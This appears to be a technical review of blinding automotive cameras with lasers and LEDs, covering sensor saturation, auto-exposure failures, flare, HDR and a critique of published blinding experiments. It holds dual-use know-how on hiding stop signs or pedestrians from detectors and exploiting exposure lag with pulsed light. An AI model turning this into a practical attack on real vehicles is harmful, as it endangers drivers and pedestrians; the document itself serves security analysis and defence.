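# Blinding vehicle cameras with intense light: overexposure, laser damage and the failure of object detection

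## How a driving camera turns light into detections

Camera blinding means shining light into a camera to hide part or all of a scene from it. This matters for cars because driver-assistance and self-driving systems rely on cameras to find signs, vehicles and people. For example, a bright beam aimed at an approaching car from beside a stop sign can make the car's camera record a white patch where the sign should be, while a pedestrian outside the beam can still read the sign.

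In *SoK*, a review of security research on vehicle cameras, Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024) demonstrated blinding with a real stop sign, a laser and a cheap Raspberry Pi camera. With the laser off, their object detector (a neural network that outputs boxes, class labels and confidence scores for the objects in an image) found the sign with a score of 0.9996 out of 1. With the laser on, it did not find the sign at all. The overexposed patch in the image was reddish because the laser mainly overwhelmed the pixels that record red light. This was a single demonstration with a camera that did not come from a car, so it does not show how often blinding works.

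### From the lens to the image signal processor

The lens focuses light from each point in the scene onto one spot on the image sensor, but in any lens some light scatters off dust, scratches and the edge of the aperture, and some bounces between the glass surfaces. This stray light, called flare, covers parts of the image away from the source.

At night, even faint flare can be brighter than the dark parts of a scene. Liu, Shah and Wandell (2024), in *ISETHDR*, a simulation of night driving scenes, note that modern lens coatings typically reflect less than 1% of the light at each surface. Light has to reflect twice to reach the sensor this way, so any one pair of surfaces usually adds less than a ten-thousandth of the source's intensity. But a headlamp can be 100,000 times as bright as the dark areas near it. At these limits, the flare would be ten times as bright as the road it covers.

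After the lens, light passes through a mosaic of tiny colour filters, which manufacturers put over the pixels because pixels cannot distinguish colours. The most common mosaic, the Bayer pattern, repeats a block of one red, one blue and two green filters. Some automotive sensors replace part of the mosaic with clear pixels, which let in more light, but the Bayer pattern is still in use. OMNIVISION (2025) announced an 8-megapixel sensor for exterior car cameras that has it. The mosaic explains the reddish patch in the stop sign test, because laser light has a single colour and so reaches some pixels at nearly full strength and others only weakly.

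Each pixel turns light into electric charge. A readout circuit converts the charge into a voltage and amplifies it, and an analogue-to-digital converter turns the voltage into a number. The image signal processor (ISP) then makes a picture out of these numbers. Each pixel records only one colour, so the ISP estimates the other two from neighbouring pixels. It also corrects colour and tone, removes noise, and usually reduces the number of bits per pixel. Many of these steps are trade secrets, so researchers who test a camera from outside often have to treat the ISP as a black box.

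*Typography-Based Monocular Distance Estimation for Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems* (2026), a paper on judging distance from the lettering on licence plates, gives an example of a full automotive chain. Its camera module combines a Sony sensor of 2,880 by 1,860 pixels with a separate image signal processor (ISP) and delivers 25 frames per second. The sensor can record a brightness range of about a million to one, but the frames that leave the ISP have only 8 bits per channel, or 256 levels. To fit the range into these levels, the ISP compresses bright and dark areas, a step called tone mapping. The detector receives only the compressed frames, in which a brightness difference that the sensor recorded can end up very small.

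Cameras also use the brightness of recent images to set the exposure of the next ones, a feedback loop known as auto-exposure.

### What one pixel records

The European Machine Vision Association publishes a standard for measuring cameras, and EMVA (2021) gives the usual model of a pixel. It starts with irradiance, the light power per unit area, here at the surface of the sensor. The average number of photons that hit a pixel during one frame is

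photons = E × A × t × λ / (h × c)

where E is the irradiance, A the area of the pixel, t the exposure time and λ the wavelength. The remaining two symbols are constants of nature, Planck's constant h and the speed of light c. The pixel converts a fraction of these photons, the quantum efficiency η, into electrons. For light of a given colour, the collected charge is therefore proportional to irradiance times exposure time. Gain, K, is the number of digital steps per electron. Leaving out noise and the small signal that a pixel produces in the dark, the digital value is

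value = K × η × photons

This straight line holds only up to a point, because both the pixel and the converter have limits. A pixel can store a limited number of electrons, called its full-well capacity. A converter with k bits can output numbers only up to 2^k − 1, which is 4,095 for a 12-bit camera. According to EMVA, the camera normally reaches the digital limit first.

Suppose a pixel 3 micrometres wide receives green light (0.55 micrometres) at 1 microwatt per square centimetre for 10 milliseconds. About 2,500 photons arrive. With a quantum efficiency of 60%, the pixel collects about 1,500 electrons, and with a gain of half a step per electron, its output is about 750. The output reaches its maximum of 4,095 when the light is roughly five and a half times as strong, so the pixel gives the same reading at six times the original light as at 600 times.

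A pixel is saturated when it has reached its maximum value and more light no longer changes it. Saturation causes clipping, the loss of differences between bright parts of a scene because the camera records them all at the maximum. An image is overexposed when so many pixels are saturated that scene detail is lost. If the camera records both a stop sign and the glare in front of it as 4,095, there is no edge between them, and later processing of that frame cannot recover one from those pixels.

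*Multi-Exposure HDR Imaging*, a review by Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026), includes the cut-off in its pixel equation by taking the smaller of the computed signal and the saturation level. (Its "gain" divides the signal, while EMVA's multiplies it, so the two are not interchangeable.) The review treats the signal-to-noise ratio of a saturated pixel as zero. This is a useful way to think about blinding, because a white pixel looks like a strong signal but contains almost no information about the scene, only a lower bound on how bright that spot was.

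A shorter exposure reduces the charge each pixel collects, which helps keep both the pixel from filling up and its digital value from reaching the maximum. Lowering the gain helps only with the digital limit, because the amplifier acts after the pixel has collected its charge and cannot undo saturation there.

### Dynamic range and HDR imaging

Dynamic range is the ratio between the brightest and the darkest light a camera can record in one image. EMVA defines it as the light level at saturation divided by the lowest detectable level, where the signal equals the noise. For image sensors, engineers usually express this ratio in decibels (dB) as 20 times its base-10 logarithm, so every additional 20 dB multiplies the ratio by ten. *Dynamic Range Beyond Bit Depth of a CMOS Image Sensor* (2026) reports a laboratory experiment that recorded signals from about 10 to about 10 million. That is a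 ratio of about a million, or 10^6, which equals 20 × 6 = 120 dB.

The 100,000-to-one contrast around a headlamp corresponds to 100 dB, and ordinary cameras cover much less. An ideal 8-bit image spans 48 dB, and the standard sensor used in *Single-shot HDR using conventional image sensor shutter functions and optical randomization* (2025) is specified at 65 dB, or about 1,800 to one. Human eyes adapt to very large differences in brightness, which is partly why a person can often make out a scene that a camera loses.

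A fixed short exposure does not solve the problem. Liu and colleagues estimate that in large parts of a night scene, a small pixel collects only a few dozen photons in 16 milliseconds, which already makes the image noisy. They also compared phone photographs of a night road taken at exposures from 5 to 40 milliseconds. Cyclists in front of headlamps became easier to see as the exposure increased, but at 40 milliseconds the flare covered much of them.

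High dynamic range (HDR) imaging gets around this by combining exposures or pixels of different sensitivity. In the multi-exposure method, the camera takes two or more pictures in quick succession and the processor merges them, using the short exposure for detail in bright areas and the long one for detail in dark areas. TechInsights' *Image Sensors Technology* describes an automotive design from the manufacturer Onsemi that reaches 150 dB this way, with about 110 dB from a long exposure and 40 dB from a short one.

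This method works best when the scene and the light stay the same between exposures. If something moves, the merged image can show ghosts. In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) deliberately varied the light by pulsing it. On one home security camera, the pulses made the final picture darker than it was with no added light, whereas saturation would be expected to brighten it.

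Split-pixel sensors avoid the delay by recording bright and dark areas at the same time. Each pixel contains a large and a small photodetector. In the design that Liu and colleagues simulated, the small one is 100 times less sensitive, and the sensor reads the large one twice, with high and with low gain. For each pixel, the processor averages the two readings if neither is saturated, uses the low-gain reading if only the high-gain one is saturated, and uses the small detector if both are. *HDR image sensors integrate with autonomous platforms* (Mitra, 2026) reports that a split-pixel automotive sensor reached a dynamic range of up to 140 dB, or ten million to one, in a single exposure.

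A wider dynamic range does not always improve detection. Liu and colleagues found no significant gain from the split-pixel design across their whole simulated dataset. The detection score for cars stayed at 0.39, and the score for people went from 0.224 to 0.244. The design clearly helped in particular scenes, such as a tunnel exit or a motorcyclist in front of headlamps. These scenes resemble blinding, so the average probably understates how much HDR can help against it. In the stop sign test, the detector found the sign again, with a score of 0.9895, when the camera's HDR mode was switched on. HDR only raises the light level at which an image saturates, however, so a bright enough light can still saturate it.

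Researchers have also tried to remove the saturation limit. Contreras, Monroy and Bacca (2025), in *High Dynamic Range Modulo Imaging for Robust Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, studied "modulo" sensors, whose pixels reset at saturation and resume counting. An algorithm then recovers the image by working out how many times each pixel reset. In their experiments, a standard detector did about as well on the recovered images as on HDR images, and much better than on saturated ones.

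### Confidence scores and the threshold

The finished image goes to the object detector. For each candidate object, the detector outputs a box, a label and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. The software then discards every candidate whose score is below the confidence threshold, which the developers choose. With a threshold of 0.5, a stop sign whose score drops from 0.51 to 0.49 no longer reaches the rest of the driving software.

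When a detector misses a sign, it may have found no trace of it, or it may have had a weak candidate just under the threshold. Kühr and colleagues do not give a threshold for their test, so the blank entry for the blinded sign could mean either. Detection rates from two experiments are also hard to compare unless both used the same threshold.

Developers can lower the threshold to keep weak detections, but this also lets through more false ones, while raising it discards information that was still usable. The licence-plate paper gives an example of a similar cut-off in text recognition. In 36.6% of frames the software returned no confident reading of the plate, and a frame below the acceptance threshold counted as a miss even if the letters were clear enough to measure the distance.

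A detector can also be wrong when its score is high. While the laser was on in the stop sign test, the detector labelled a building as a train with a score of 0.9923, so even a threshold of 0.99 would have kept this false detection.

### Four effects that are easy to confuse

Researchers have used light against cameras in ways that differ in how long the effects last and how much control the attacker has. This report covers temporary blinding and permanent sensor damage. Misreadings chosen by the attacker and row-by-row stripes in the image often come up in the same literature, but they work differently.

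Temporary blinding, or dazzling, is overexposure that lasts until the light is gone and the camera has readjusted. *Towards Robust Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Modas, Sanchez-Matilla and colleagues, 2020) attributes it to the camera being unable to reduce its exposure or gain far enough. It can affect all or part of the image. The attacker hides objects but does not choose what the detector outputs instead. In the stop sign test, for example, the train detection was unintended.

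A laser can heat a camera's sensor enough to change its output permanently, and this has reportedly happened to consumer cameras at laser shows. *Learning to See Through Dazzle* (2024), a paper on protecting cameras from lasers, puts the damage threshold of silicon sensors at typically six to nine orders of magnitude above their saturation level. An experiment that saturates a sensor therefore does not show that the same light would damage it.

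Some attackers want the software to make a particular mistake, such as reading a stop sign as a speed limit. This requires a light pattern designed to fool the recognition software, and the rest of the image may look nearly normal. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) did this with infrared light on traffic signs, including in tests where a car drove past the sign. Success depended partly on the camera's position relative to the sign. Such an attack does not need overexposure, because the pattern adds misleading detail rather than removing detail as blinding does.

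Most camera sensors use a rolling shutter, which exposes and reads the rows of an image one after another. If a lamp flickers quickly, it is on while some rows are exposed and off for others, so the image shows bright stripes. Steady light leaves no stripes because it reaches every row for the same length of time. Dimmed LED lights cause stripes by accident. *They See Me Rollin'* (Köhler, Lovisotto and colleagues, 2021) used a flickering laser to create them on purpose. In tests partly simulated on driving footage, the stripes hid up to 75% of the objects that detectors would otherwise find. The paper presents this attack as stealthier than blinding, which simple checks can detect because it suddenly changes the whole image.

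## How auto-exposure works and where it fails

A vehicle camera must handle light levels that differ by a factor of thousands within one journey. For example, *Bracketing Shows the Way* (Gamache, Lavertu and colleagues, 2026) gives 30 lux for the inside of a tunnel and 80,000 lux for the scene at its exit, a ratio of about 2,700. Many sensors cover a much smaller range in one image. For its automotive MT9V022 sensor, onsemi specifies about 54 dB, or roughly 500 to one. Auto-exposure shifts this range up or down to match the current light.

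### The feedback loop

onsemi describes a typical loop in the datasheet of a related sensor, the MT9V024. While the sensor reads out a frame, it builds a histogram, which counts how many pixels have each brightness value. From the histogram, a control unit works out how bright the image is and compares this with a target. If the image is too bright, the unit shortens the exposure time or lowers the gain, and if it is too dark, the unit does the opposite. The new settings apply to a later frame, and the process starts again.

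The order of the two adjustments matters. onsemi recommends lengthening the exposure first and raising the gain only when the exposure time has reached its maximum. The reason is noise. Yan, Bryson and Dansereau (2025), in *JOCA*, a paper on designing driving cameras together with their exposure control, use this model for the noise of a pixel:

noise variance = g × σp² × I + g² × σr²

Here g is the gain relative to a reference setting, I is the pixel's value, and σp and σr are measured constants for photon noise and thermal noise. The thermal part grows with the square of the gain. A longer exposure brightens the image without amplifying this noise.

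Both adjustments have limits. On the MT9V024, the exposure time ranges from 1 to 2,047 row-times (a row-time is how long the sensor takes to read one row), and the gain from 1 to about 4. Together they let the camera vary image brightness by a factor of about 8,000.

A simple version of the update rule is

next exposure = current exposure × (target ÷ measured brightness)^a

where "exposure" means exposure time multiplied by gain, and the camera keeps the result within its limits. The exponent a, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the step. With a = 1, the loop tries to correct the whole error at once. With a = 0.5, an image that is 16 times too bright becomes 4 times too bright after one correction and twice too bright after two, as long as it is not saturated.

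Real cameras use many variants of this rule. *Pixel-wise Exposure for Highly Robust In-Vehicle Remote-PPG* (2026), a paper on measuring a driver's heart rate with a camera, lists several. Some search for the right exposure with numerical root-finding, some change the target when the scene is lit from behind, and some count bright and dark pixels to react faster. All of them choose a single exposure setting for the whole image, so they cannot brighten shadows and darken glare in the same frame.

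### Why developers slow the loop down

Setting a = 1 to correct every error immediately causes problems because new settings take time to appear. On the MT9V024, when the loop calculates a new exposure time during one frame, the change first shows up two frames later, because the sensor is already exposing the next frame with the old setting.

Suppose an image is four times too bright and the loop cuts the exposure to a quarter. The next frame still has the old exposure, so it is also four times too bright. If the loop reacts to that frame too, it cuts the exposure by another factor of four, and the image ends up four times too dark. The loop then overcorrects in the other direction, and the brightness swings back and forth.

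Developers can avoid this by taking smaller steps or by waiting a few frames between corrections. The MT9V024 supports both, with a low-pass filter that smooths out sudden changes and a setting for how many frames to skip. A slower loop also keeps the image steady when something bright passes through it briefly, but the camera takes longer to adapt to a lasting change in light. Gamache and colleagues describe the same trade-off for their own exposure controller, where a faster response could make the exposure less stable.

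The loop can fail in three ways, which are easiest to compare on a single hypothetical camera. Its pixel values range from 0 to 4,095 and its exposure time from 20 microseconds to 10 milliseconds. At dusk, the loop has reached its target average of 1,000 with a 1-millisecond exposure and the lowest gain. A pedestrian in a dark coat has a value of 200, and the road behind them has a value of 300. Noise makes each pixel vary by about 5.

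### When the loop runs out of range

*Remote Attacks on Automated Vehicles Sensors* (Petit, Stottelaar and colleagues, 2015) defines blinding as the point where the camera can no longer lower its exposure or gain, so the image stays overexposed. This is narrower than the everyday meaning, since a light can also hide things from a camera whose auto-exposure can still adjust.

Suppose a strong light and its flare add 250,000 to every pixel value in the example camera at the dusk setting. The loop shortens the exposure from 1 millisecond to its minimum of 20 microseconds. This reduces the added light fifty-fold, to 5,000, which is still above the maximum pixel value of 4,095, so every pixel stays white while the light is on.

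In daylight, the auto-exposure loop may have little room to shorten the exposure further, even before an attack. Köhler and colleagues checked the exposure times that auto-exposure set outdoors on the camera they used for their rolling-shutter patterns, apparently an Axis surveillance camera. It set 200 microseconds on a cloudy day and 32 microseconds on a sunny one. The 32 microseconds was also the shortest exposure in the range they recorded for the Axis, so the loop may already have been at or near its limit.

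For comparison, Gamache and colleagues set a minimum exposure time of 19 microseconds for their camera. A camera with this minimum could shorten a 200-microsecond exposure by a factor of about ten, but a 32-microsecond exposure only by a factor of 1.7. These figures give only a rough idea of the margin because they come from different cameras with different lenses, and neither was a production car camera.

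Control also gets coarser near the shortest exposure. The MT9V024's auto-exposure rounds to whole row-times, so its last step, from two row-times to one, halves the brightness. onsemi recommends manual control for short exposures if the response must be smoother.

A camera is harder to blind in sunshine than at night, even though auto-exposure has less room to adjust in sunshine. At its shortest exposure and lowest gain, a camera saturates at the same light level at any time of day. In sunshine, it is already close to these settings, but an added light must be strong to hide the bright scene. At night, auto-exposure has much more room to adjust, but a far weaker light can hide the dim scene, often long before auto-exposure reaches its limit.

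### When the average is right but the scene is lost

The loop can also reach its target and still produce a useless image. At night, headlights make the camera reduce its exposure, and traffic signs, road edges and pedestrians in the background can become too dark to see. Petit and colleagues give this example and say that Google's driverless car had this problem.

In the example camera, suppose a light covers 30% of the image and would give those pixels a value of 100,000 at the dusk setting if they could go that high. The loop shortens the exposure to about 33 microseconds, which lowers the bright area to about 3,300 and returns the average of the whole image to its target of 1,000. But the pedestrian's value drops from 200 to about 7 and the road's from 300 to about 10, so they now differ by about 3, which is less than the noise.

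The size of the bright area makes a big difference. If the same light covers only 20% of the image, the loop settles at about 226 microseconds. The bright area stays white, but the pedestrian is still visible, with a value of 45 against the road's 68.

This happens because a saturated pixel counts as 4,095 in the average no matter how bright the light is. If the bright area covers less than about 24% of the image (1,000 ÷ 4,095), the loop can reach its target while leaving that area white. If it covers more, the loop has to shorten the exposure until the bright area is no longer saturated, which darkens everything else. Real cameras may weight parts of the image differently, so the change may be more gradual or happen at a different size.

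A dark background can cause the reverse error. *Optimize-at-Capture* (2026), another paper on heart-rate monitoring in cars, shows frames from a camera inside the cabin. The dark roof and rear seats filled most of the image, so auto-exposure lengthened the exposure and overexposed the driver's face. A shorter exposure would have preserved the face, so the fault lay in the choice of target, not the camera's range.

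### When the loop lags behind

A sudden change of light can also make images unusable for a short time, even if the loop eventually reaches a good exposure. Suppose the car with the example camera leaves a tunnel and the whole scene becomes 40 times as bright. The right exposure is now 25 microseconds, which is within the camera's range. But the average cannot read higher than 4,095, so the loop measures the image as about four times too bright when it is really 40 times too bright.

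Even with a = 1, the loop therefore reduces the exposure by a factor of only about four at a time, from 1 millisecond to 244 microseconds and then to 60 microseconds. At 244 microseconds, most of the image is still white. At 60 microseconds, the average is about 2,400, and much of the scene is visible again. If each change takes two frames to appear and the loop waits for it, the camera loses four frames with a = 1 and eight with a = 0.5.

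This matches onsemi's datasheets, which list a typical settling time of fewer than 10 frames for automatic gain and exposure. At 30 frames per second, ten frames last a third of a second, during which a car on a motorway travels about 10 metres.

The loop adjusts more easily when the scene goes from bright to dark. If the scene becomes 40 times darker, the average drops from 1,000 to 25. The loop can still measure this value and, apart from noise, estimate the full correction from one frame.

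Gamache and colleagues measured this lag at a real tunnel exit. They mounted two cameras on a one-fifth-scale remote-controlled car and drove it out of the tunnel five times with each exposure method. The car was much slower than a full-size one, so they lowered the frame rate to 4 frames per second so that it moved about as far between frames as a full-size car would at 32 metres per second, filmed at 30 frames per second.

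With ordinary auto-exposure, almost the whole image became saturated at the exit. For about a second, the software found almost no points it could confidently match from one frame to the next. At lower simulated speeds, ordinary auto-exposure did about as well as the researchers' method, which takes images at several exposures in turn. At higher speeds, position errors with ordinary auto-exposure rose sharply.

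The one-second figure needs some care because at 4 frames per second it amounts to about four frames, which would last only 0.13 seconds at 30 frames per second. The experiment also tested how well software tracked the car's position, not object detection, although an object detector cannot detect much in an almost completely white frame either. Yan and colleagues, who study object detection for driving, also report that auto-exposure based on average brightness often saturates after an abrupt change from dark to bright.

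Someone can also cause this lag on purpose by switching a light on and off, because the loop has to settle again each time. Petit and colleagues treat this as a separate attack, "confusing the auto controls", and note that bursts of light are harder for the system to detect than a constant beam. They think a camera can adapt more gradually when a car drives out of a tunnel, but the results of Gamache and colleagues suggest that this is not always true, at least at motorway speeds.

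### Is a small saturated spot a failure?

Many good images contain a few saturated pixels. A camera recording a road at night will usually overexpose the centre of a street lamp. This is the right exposure, because one short enough to show the bulb would leave the road too dark to see.

Auto-exposure based on an average barely reacts to small spots. In the example camera, a white spot that covers 1% of the image raises an average of 1,000 by at most 41. Gamache and colleagues note a similar weakness in their own controller, which uses the brightest and darkest pixels instead of the average. An extremely bright or dark region may at first be too small to affect it.

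When the spot covers something important, such as a stop sign, it is harder to judge whether auto-exposure has failed. The answer depends on what a shorter exposure would have shown. If it would have revealed the sign without losing the rest of the scene, auto-exposure chose badly, as it did with the driver's face. If it would have revealed the sign but hidden the road, the scene exceeded the camera's dynamic range, and no single exposure would have worked. If the sign stays white even at the shortest exposure, that part of the image is too bright for auto-exposure to correct.

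In the stop sign test by Kühr and colleagues, the light hid the sign, but HDR mode made it visible again. This suggests that the light had exceeded the dynamic range of a normal image but not the full range the sensor could record, so it would be wrong to call the result a failure of the auto-exposure loop.

Simulations often leave out the auto-exposure loop. In *Detecting and Identifying Optical Signal Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue that an attacker does not need to blind the whole camera, so they model a laser as a round bright spot on an otherwise normal image. The idea is sensible, but their spots have a radius of at least half the image's height, and a real camera might well darken the rest of the image in response to a spot that large. Because they added the spots to finished images, the rest of the scene stays as bright as before.

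### How flare spreads a point of light

A lens focuses light from a distant laser onto a tiny spot. For green light and a lens with an f-number of 2, the bright centre of an ideal spot has a radius of about 1.3 micrometres, which is smaller than most pixels. In practice, a laser can white out a large part of an image, even though such a spot would hide almost nothing on its own.

*Laser Safety Calculations for Imaging Sensors* (2019), from the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, explains this with two effects. One is diffraction, the spreading of light as it passes through the lens opening. It surrounds the bright centre with faint rings, whose average brightness falls with the cube of the distance from the centre, so at ten times the distance they are a thousand times fainter.

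The other effect is scattering, which is the main cause of flare far from the source. A camera lens contains several glass elements, each with two slightly rough surfaces that scatter light, and the scattered light adds up. At the centre of the spot, this light is several orders of magnitude weaker than the focused light, but it fades more slowly with distance, so it reaches much further across the sensor.

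The size of the white area therefore depends on how far the source exceeds the saturation level. Flare from a source only ten times too bright for the sensor is too faint to matter, but if the source is a million times too bright, even flare with a millionth of its brightness saturates the pixels it reaches.

Stein and Stern (2023), in *Imperceptible CMOS camera dazzle for adversarial attacks on deep neural networks*, cite early research on infrared cameras in which the diameter of the saturated area grew with the cube root of the irradiance. They write "third power", but their equation has the cube root. This fits the diffraction pattern, because if brightness falls with the cube of the distance from the center, doubling the diameter takes eight times as much light. Scattered light can fall off more slowly, so the saturated area can grow faster than this in a lens that scatters a lot.

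The Fraunhofer model assumes clean, smooth lens surfaces and leaves out light that bounces repeatedly between them or off the housing. A car camera behind a dirty windscreen probably has more flare than the model predicts.

Flare spreads the light from a small source over many pixels, so a source that would otherwise be too small to affect the average can make the loop darken the whole image. Flare also reduces contrast in areas it does not saturate, and auto-exposure cannot undo this. If flare adds 2,700 to the pedestrian and the road in the example, their values become 2,900 and 3,000, so the pedestrian is only 3% darker than the road instead of 33%. Halving the exposure halves both values, which leaves the pedestrian 3% darker.

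### Ambient light

Petit and colleagues explain the effect of ambient light through auto-exposure. In a bright place, the camera has already reduced its exposure, so it takes more added light to saturate the image. This explanation works well for the first moments after a light comes on. But once auto-exposure has had time to adjust, a camera in the dark can also reach its shortest exposure, so the starting exposure matters less.

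The flare's brightness relative to the scene still matters then. Flare that can hide a dark road at night would be invisible on a sunlit road thousands of times as bright. Köhler and colleagues note that in bright surroundings, a light often overwhelms only one area of the image and its effect fades quickly outside that area.

### Distance, LEDs and narrow beams

The light of an ordinary LED spreads out as it travels. At twice the distance, the same light covers four times the area, so the irradiance at the lens falls to a quarter. This is the inverse-square law:

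irradiance at distance z = irradiance at distance z₁ × (z₁ ÷ z)²

To keep the irradiance at the lens constant, the light output has to grow with the square of the distance. It takes four times as much light at twice the distance and 100 times as much at ten times.

Petit and colleagues cite the inverse-square law but then write that the number of light sources needed "grows exponentially with the distance". Six years later, Zhang and colleagues make the same claim about the power of the light source. Both actually grow quadratically. Under the inverse-square law, going from 1 metre to 20 metres takes 400 times as much power. If the growth were exponential, with power doubling every metre, it would take about 500,000 times as much.

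The mistake makes distance seem much more protective than it is. Zhang and colleagues mention it just before concluding that LED attacks only work at close range and in the dark. Measurements may still support that conclusion for particular LEDs, but the inverse-square law does not imply it.

A laser beam behaves differently at first. The Fraunhofer paper calculates its width from

width² = (initial width)² + (spread × distance)²

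where the spread is the beam's angle in radians. Close to the laser, the initial width dominates, so the beam hardly widens and its irradiance stays almost the same. If the beam is also narrower than the lens, as it was in a measurement by Petit and colleagues, nearly all of its light can enter the camera. Far from the laser, the second term dominates, and the irradiance falls with the square of the distance, just as it does for an LED. Lasers therefore do not escape the inverse-square law, but it takes effect further away.

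The loss of light in the air is the only truly exponential factor. It matters most over long distances or in fog, and it applies to LEDs as well as lasers.

The inverse-square law describes how much light enters the lens, not how bright the source looks in the image. Stein and Stern note that lenses preserve a source's radiance, its brightness per unit of area and angle, unless the source is too small for them to resolve. When a large lamp moves away from a camera, its image shrinks but does not get dimmer at first. If the lamp saturates the pixels it covers, it keeps saturating them until its image is about as small as a pixel. Its flare fades much sooner because flare depends on the total light that enters the lens. A distant lamp can therefore still leave a white spot in the image after its flare has become too weak to hide anything.

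## What blinding tests on automotive cameras measured

Surveys of attacks on self-driving cars usually cite two laboratory experiments on camera blinding. In 2015, Petit and colleagues tested a commercial driver-assistance camera. A year later, *Can You Trust Autonomous Vehicles*, by Yan, Xu and Liu, described tests of an unnamed camera. Both teams shone cheap lights into the camera and measured how the brightness of its images changed. Only the first team checked whether software could still recognise an object, in a single short demonstration.

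### The 2015 light-source tests

Petit and colleagues used a MobilEye C2-270, a single-camera unit mounted on the windscreen below the rear-view mirror. It warns the driver about pedestrians, lane departures and the distance to the car ahead, and it dims the headlights for oncoming traffic, but it does not steer or brake the car.

In the first experiment, the camera faced a checkerboard while a light shone at it from 50, 100, 150 or 200 centimetres away. The room was either dark (0 lux) or lit (250 lux). Even the lit room was dim by outdoor standards, since the tunnel exit in the previous section measured 80,000 lux. The team tried a red laser and four kinds of LED (ultraviolet, white and two near-infrared), running each LED at half and at full power.

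To judge the effect, the researchers compared histograms of the image's brightness, divided into 256 levels, with the light off and on. They expressed the similarity of the two histograms as a correlation, where 1 means they have the same shape and a value near 0 means they have almost no similarity.

In the dark, the white LED at full power gave correlations of 0.109, 0.118, 0.230 and 0.323 from the nearest distance to the farthest, so its effect weakened with distance. It weakened much faster in the lit room, where the correlations were 0.400, 0.777, 0.941 and 0.927, and the histogram hardly changed at 150 centimetres and beyond. The team reported a single value for the laser, 0.152, because they considered its effect independent of distance, power and room lighting. The laser's glare hid the checkerboard, which they describe as partial blinding.

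One way to check these numbers is to ask whether they follow the amount of light that reached the lens. If half power means half the light, the inverse-square law puts the dark-room results in this order:

| Power and distance | Light at the lens | White LED | Infrared LED matrix (940 nm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full, 50 cm | 100% | 0.109 | 0.613 |
| Half, 50 cm | 50% | 0.098 | 0.161 |
| Full, 100 cm | 25% | 0.118 | 0.096 |
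| Half, 100 cm | 13% | 0.120 | 0.727 |
| Full, 150 cm | 11% | 0.230 | 0.086 |
| Full, 200 cm | 6% | 0.323 | 0.069 |
| Half, 150 cm | 6% | 0.280 | 0.970 |
| Half, 200 cm | 3% | 0.748 | 0.994 |

As expected, the white LED's correlation stayed near 0.1 in strong light and rose as the light faded. The infrared results were much less consistent. With about 6% of the maximum light, the correlation was 0.069 in one test (almost total change) and 0.970 in another (almost none). At full power, the matrix seemed to blind the camera more effectively from farther away, although Petit and colleagues write that correlations rose with distance, as they expected.

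Something other than the amount of light must have differed between these tests. Auto-exposure may have settled before some images were taken but not others, or the table may contain an error. The paper reports no repeat measurements that could show which. It concludes that the infrared matrix had the most influence of all the sources in the dark, but this depends on the odd full-power values. At half power, the white LED had a stronger effect than the infrared matrix at every distance.

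### What a histogram correlation misses

A histogram does not record where each pixel is. Shuffling all the pixels of a photograph would turn it into noise but leave its histogram unchanged, so the correlation between the histograms before and after would be exactly 1.

Petit and colleagues do not give their formula, but some of their later values are negative, which fits the usual correlation coefficient:

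r = Σ(aᵢ − m)(bᵢ − m) ÷ √[Σ(aᵢ − m)² × Σ(bᵢ − m)²]

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the shares of pixels at brightness level i with the light off and on, and m is the average share, 1/256.

In an idealised checkerboard, half the pixels have a value of 40 and the other half 180. If a weak light adds 20 to every pixel, the values become 60 and 200, and the pattern is still clearly visible. But no pixel is at its old level, so the correlation is about −0.01, which looks like complete blinding.

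If a glare patch turns 10% of the image white and leaves the rest unchanged, it could easily cover a stop sign, but the correlation is 0.99, which looks like no effect. If the patch covers 30% of the image, the correlation is still 0.85.

Real histograms have broader peaks because of noise and uneven lighting, so a small shift in brightness would not lower the correlation this much. The measure still responds more to a general change in brightness than to the loss of a particular object, though the object usually matters more for driving. In the stop sign test by Kühr and colleagues, the sign with the laser below it disappeared from the detector's output, while a reference stop sign kept its score of 0.9997.

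A year before the C2-270 tests, Ritt, Koerber and colleagues (2014) used a better measure. They compared two ways of protecting cameras from laser dazzle by showing the camera a scene with triangles and running automatic pattern recognition on the images, which directly measures whether a shape is still recognisable.

*PaniCar* (2025) tested how emergency lights affect four object detectors used in driving. The researchers filmed a car for 30 seconds with its roof lights off and 30 seconds with them on, then recorded the range of each detector's confidence scores for the car at each distance. One detector, Faster R-CNN, missed the car altogether in some of its lowest-scoring frames. An average over the whole video could have hidden these misses.

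### The one recognition test

In one test, Petit and colleagues checked what the C2-270 recognised. They played dashboard footage of a road on an iPad in front of the camera. They used a simulator to send the unit a speed of 130 km/h, because it gives collision warnings only above about 40 km/h. The unit's display showed the vehicle ahead when the laser was off, but was blank when the laser was on.

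A commercial product stopped reporting a vehicle, which is stronger evidence of a safety problem than any of the correlations. However, the paper shows only one example and gives no success rate. A tablet screen is also far dimmer than a sunlit road, so the laser had less background light to overcome than it would outdoors in daylight.

The display does not show why the vehicle disappeared. The recognition software may have found nothing, or it may have detected that the image was unusable and stopped reporting. MobilEye's processing steps were not public, so the result does not show how a modern neural detector would respond.

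*Practical cyber-attacks on autonomous vehicles* (Stottelaar, 2015), a thesis by one of the paper's authors, lists three examples of effects on the software that uses the sensor data, including an attack on sensor fusion, the step that combines data from several sensors. The paper describes only two such examples, the iPad test and a test with lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The thesis calls the experiments proofs of concept, which is a fair description of how much they can support.

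All the tests took place indoors with a stationary camera. Petit and colleagues expected similar results outdoors but acknowledged that hitting a small lens on a moving car would be much harder. They planned to test moving vehicles later.

### What "blinding time" meant

The second 2015 experiment tested auto-exposure. The team replaced the checkerboard with a black curtain to make the camera as sensitive as possible, then switched a light straight to full power. They correlated the histogram of every video frame with that of the first frame. They defined "blinding time" as the time from the first drop in correlation to the first rise, if there was one.

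In the best-known result, the infrared LED matrix blinded the camera for 5.3 seconds from 50 centimetres away in the dark. The light came on about 1 second into the recording, and the correlation fell from 1 to about 0. It stayed there until the light went off at about 6 seconds, and the image recovered within 0.3 seconds.

The researchers left the light on for about 5 seconds of the 5.3-second blinding time. Only the last 0.3 seconds measure how fast the camera adjusted, in this case to darkness after the light went off. If the researchers had left the light on for a minute and the camera had still not adapted, the blinding time would have been 60.3 seconds.

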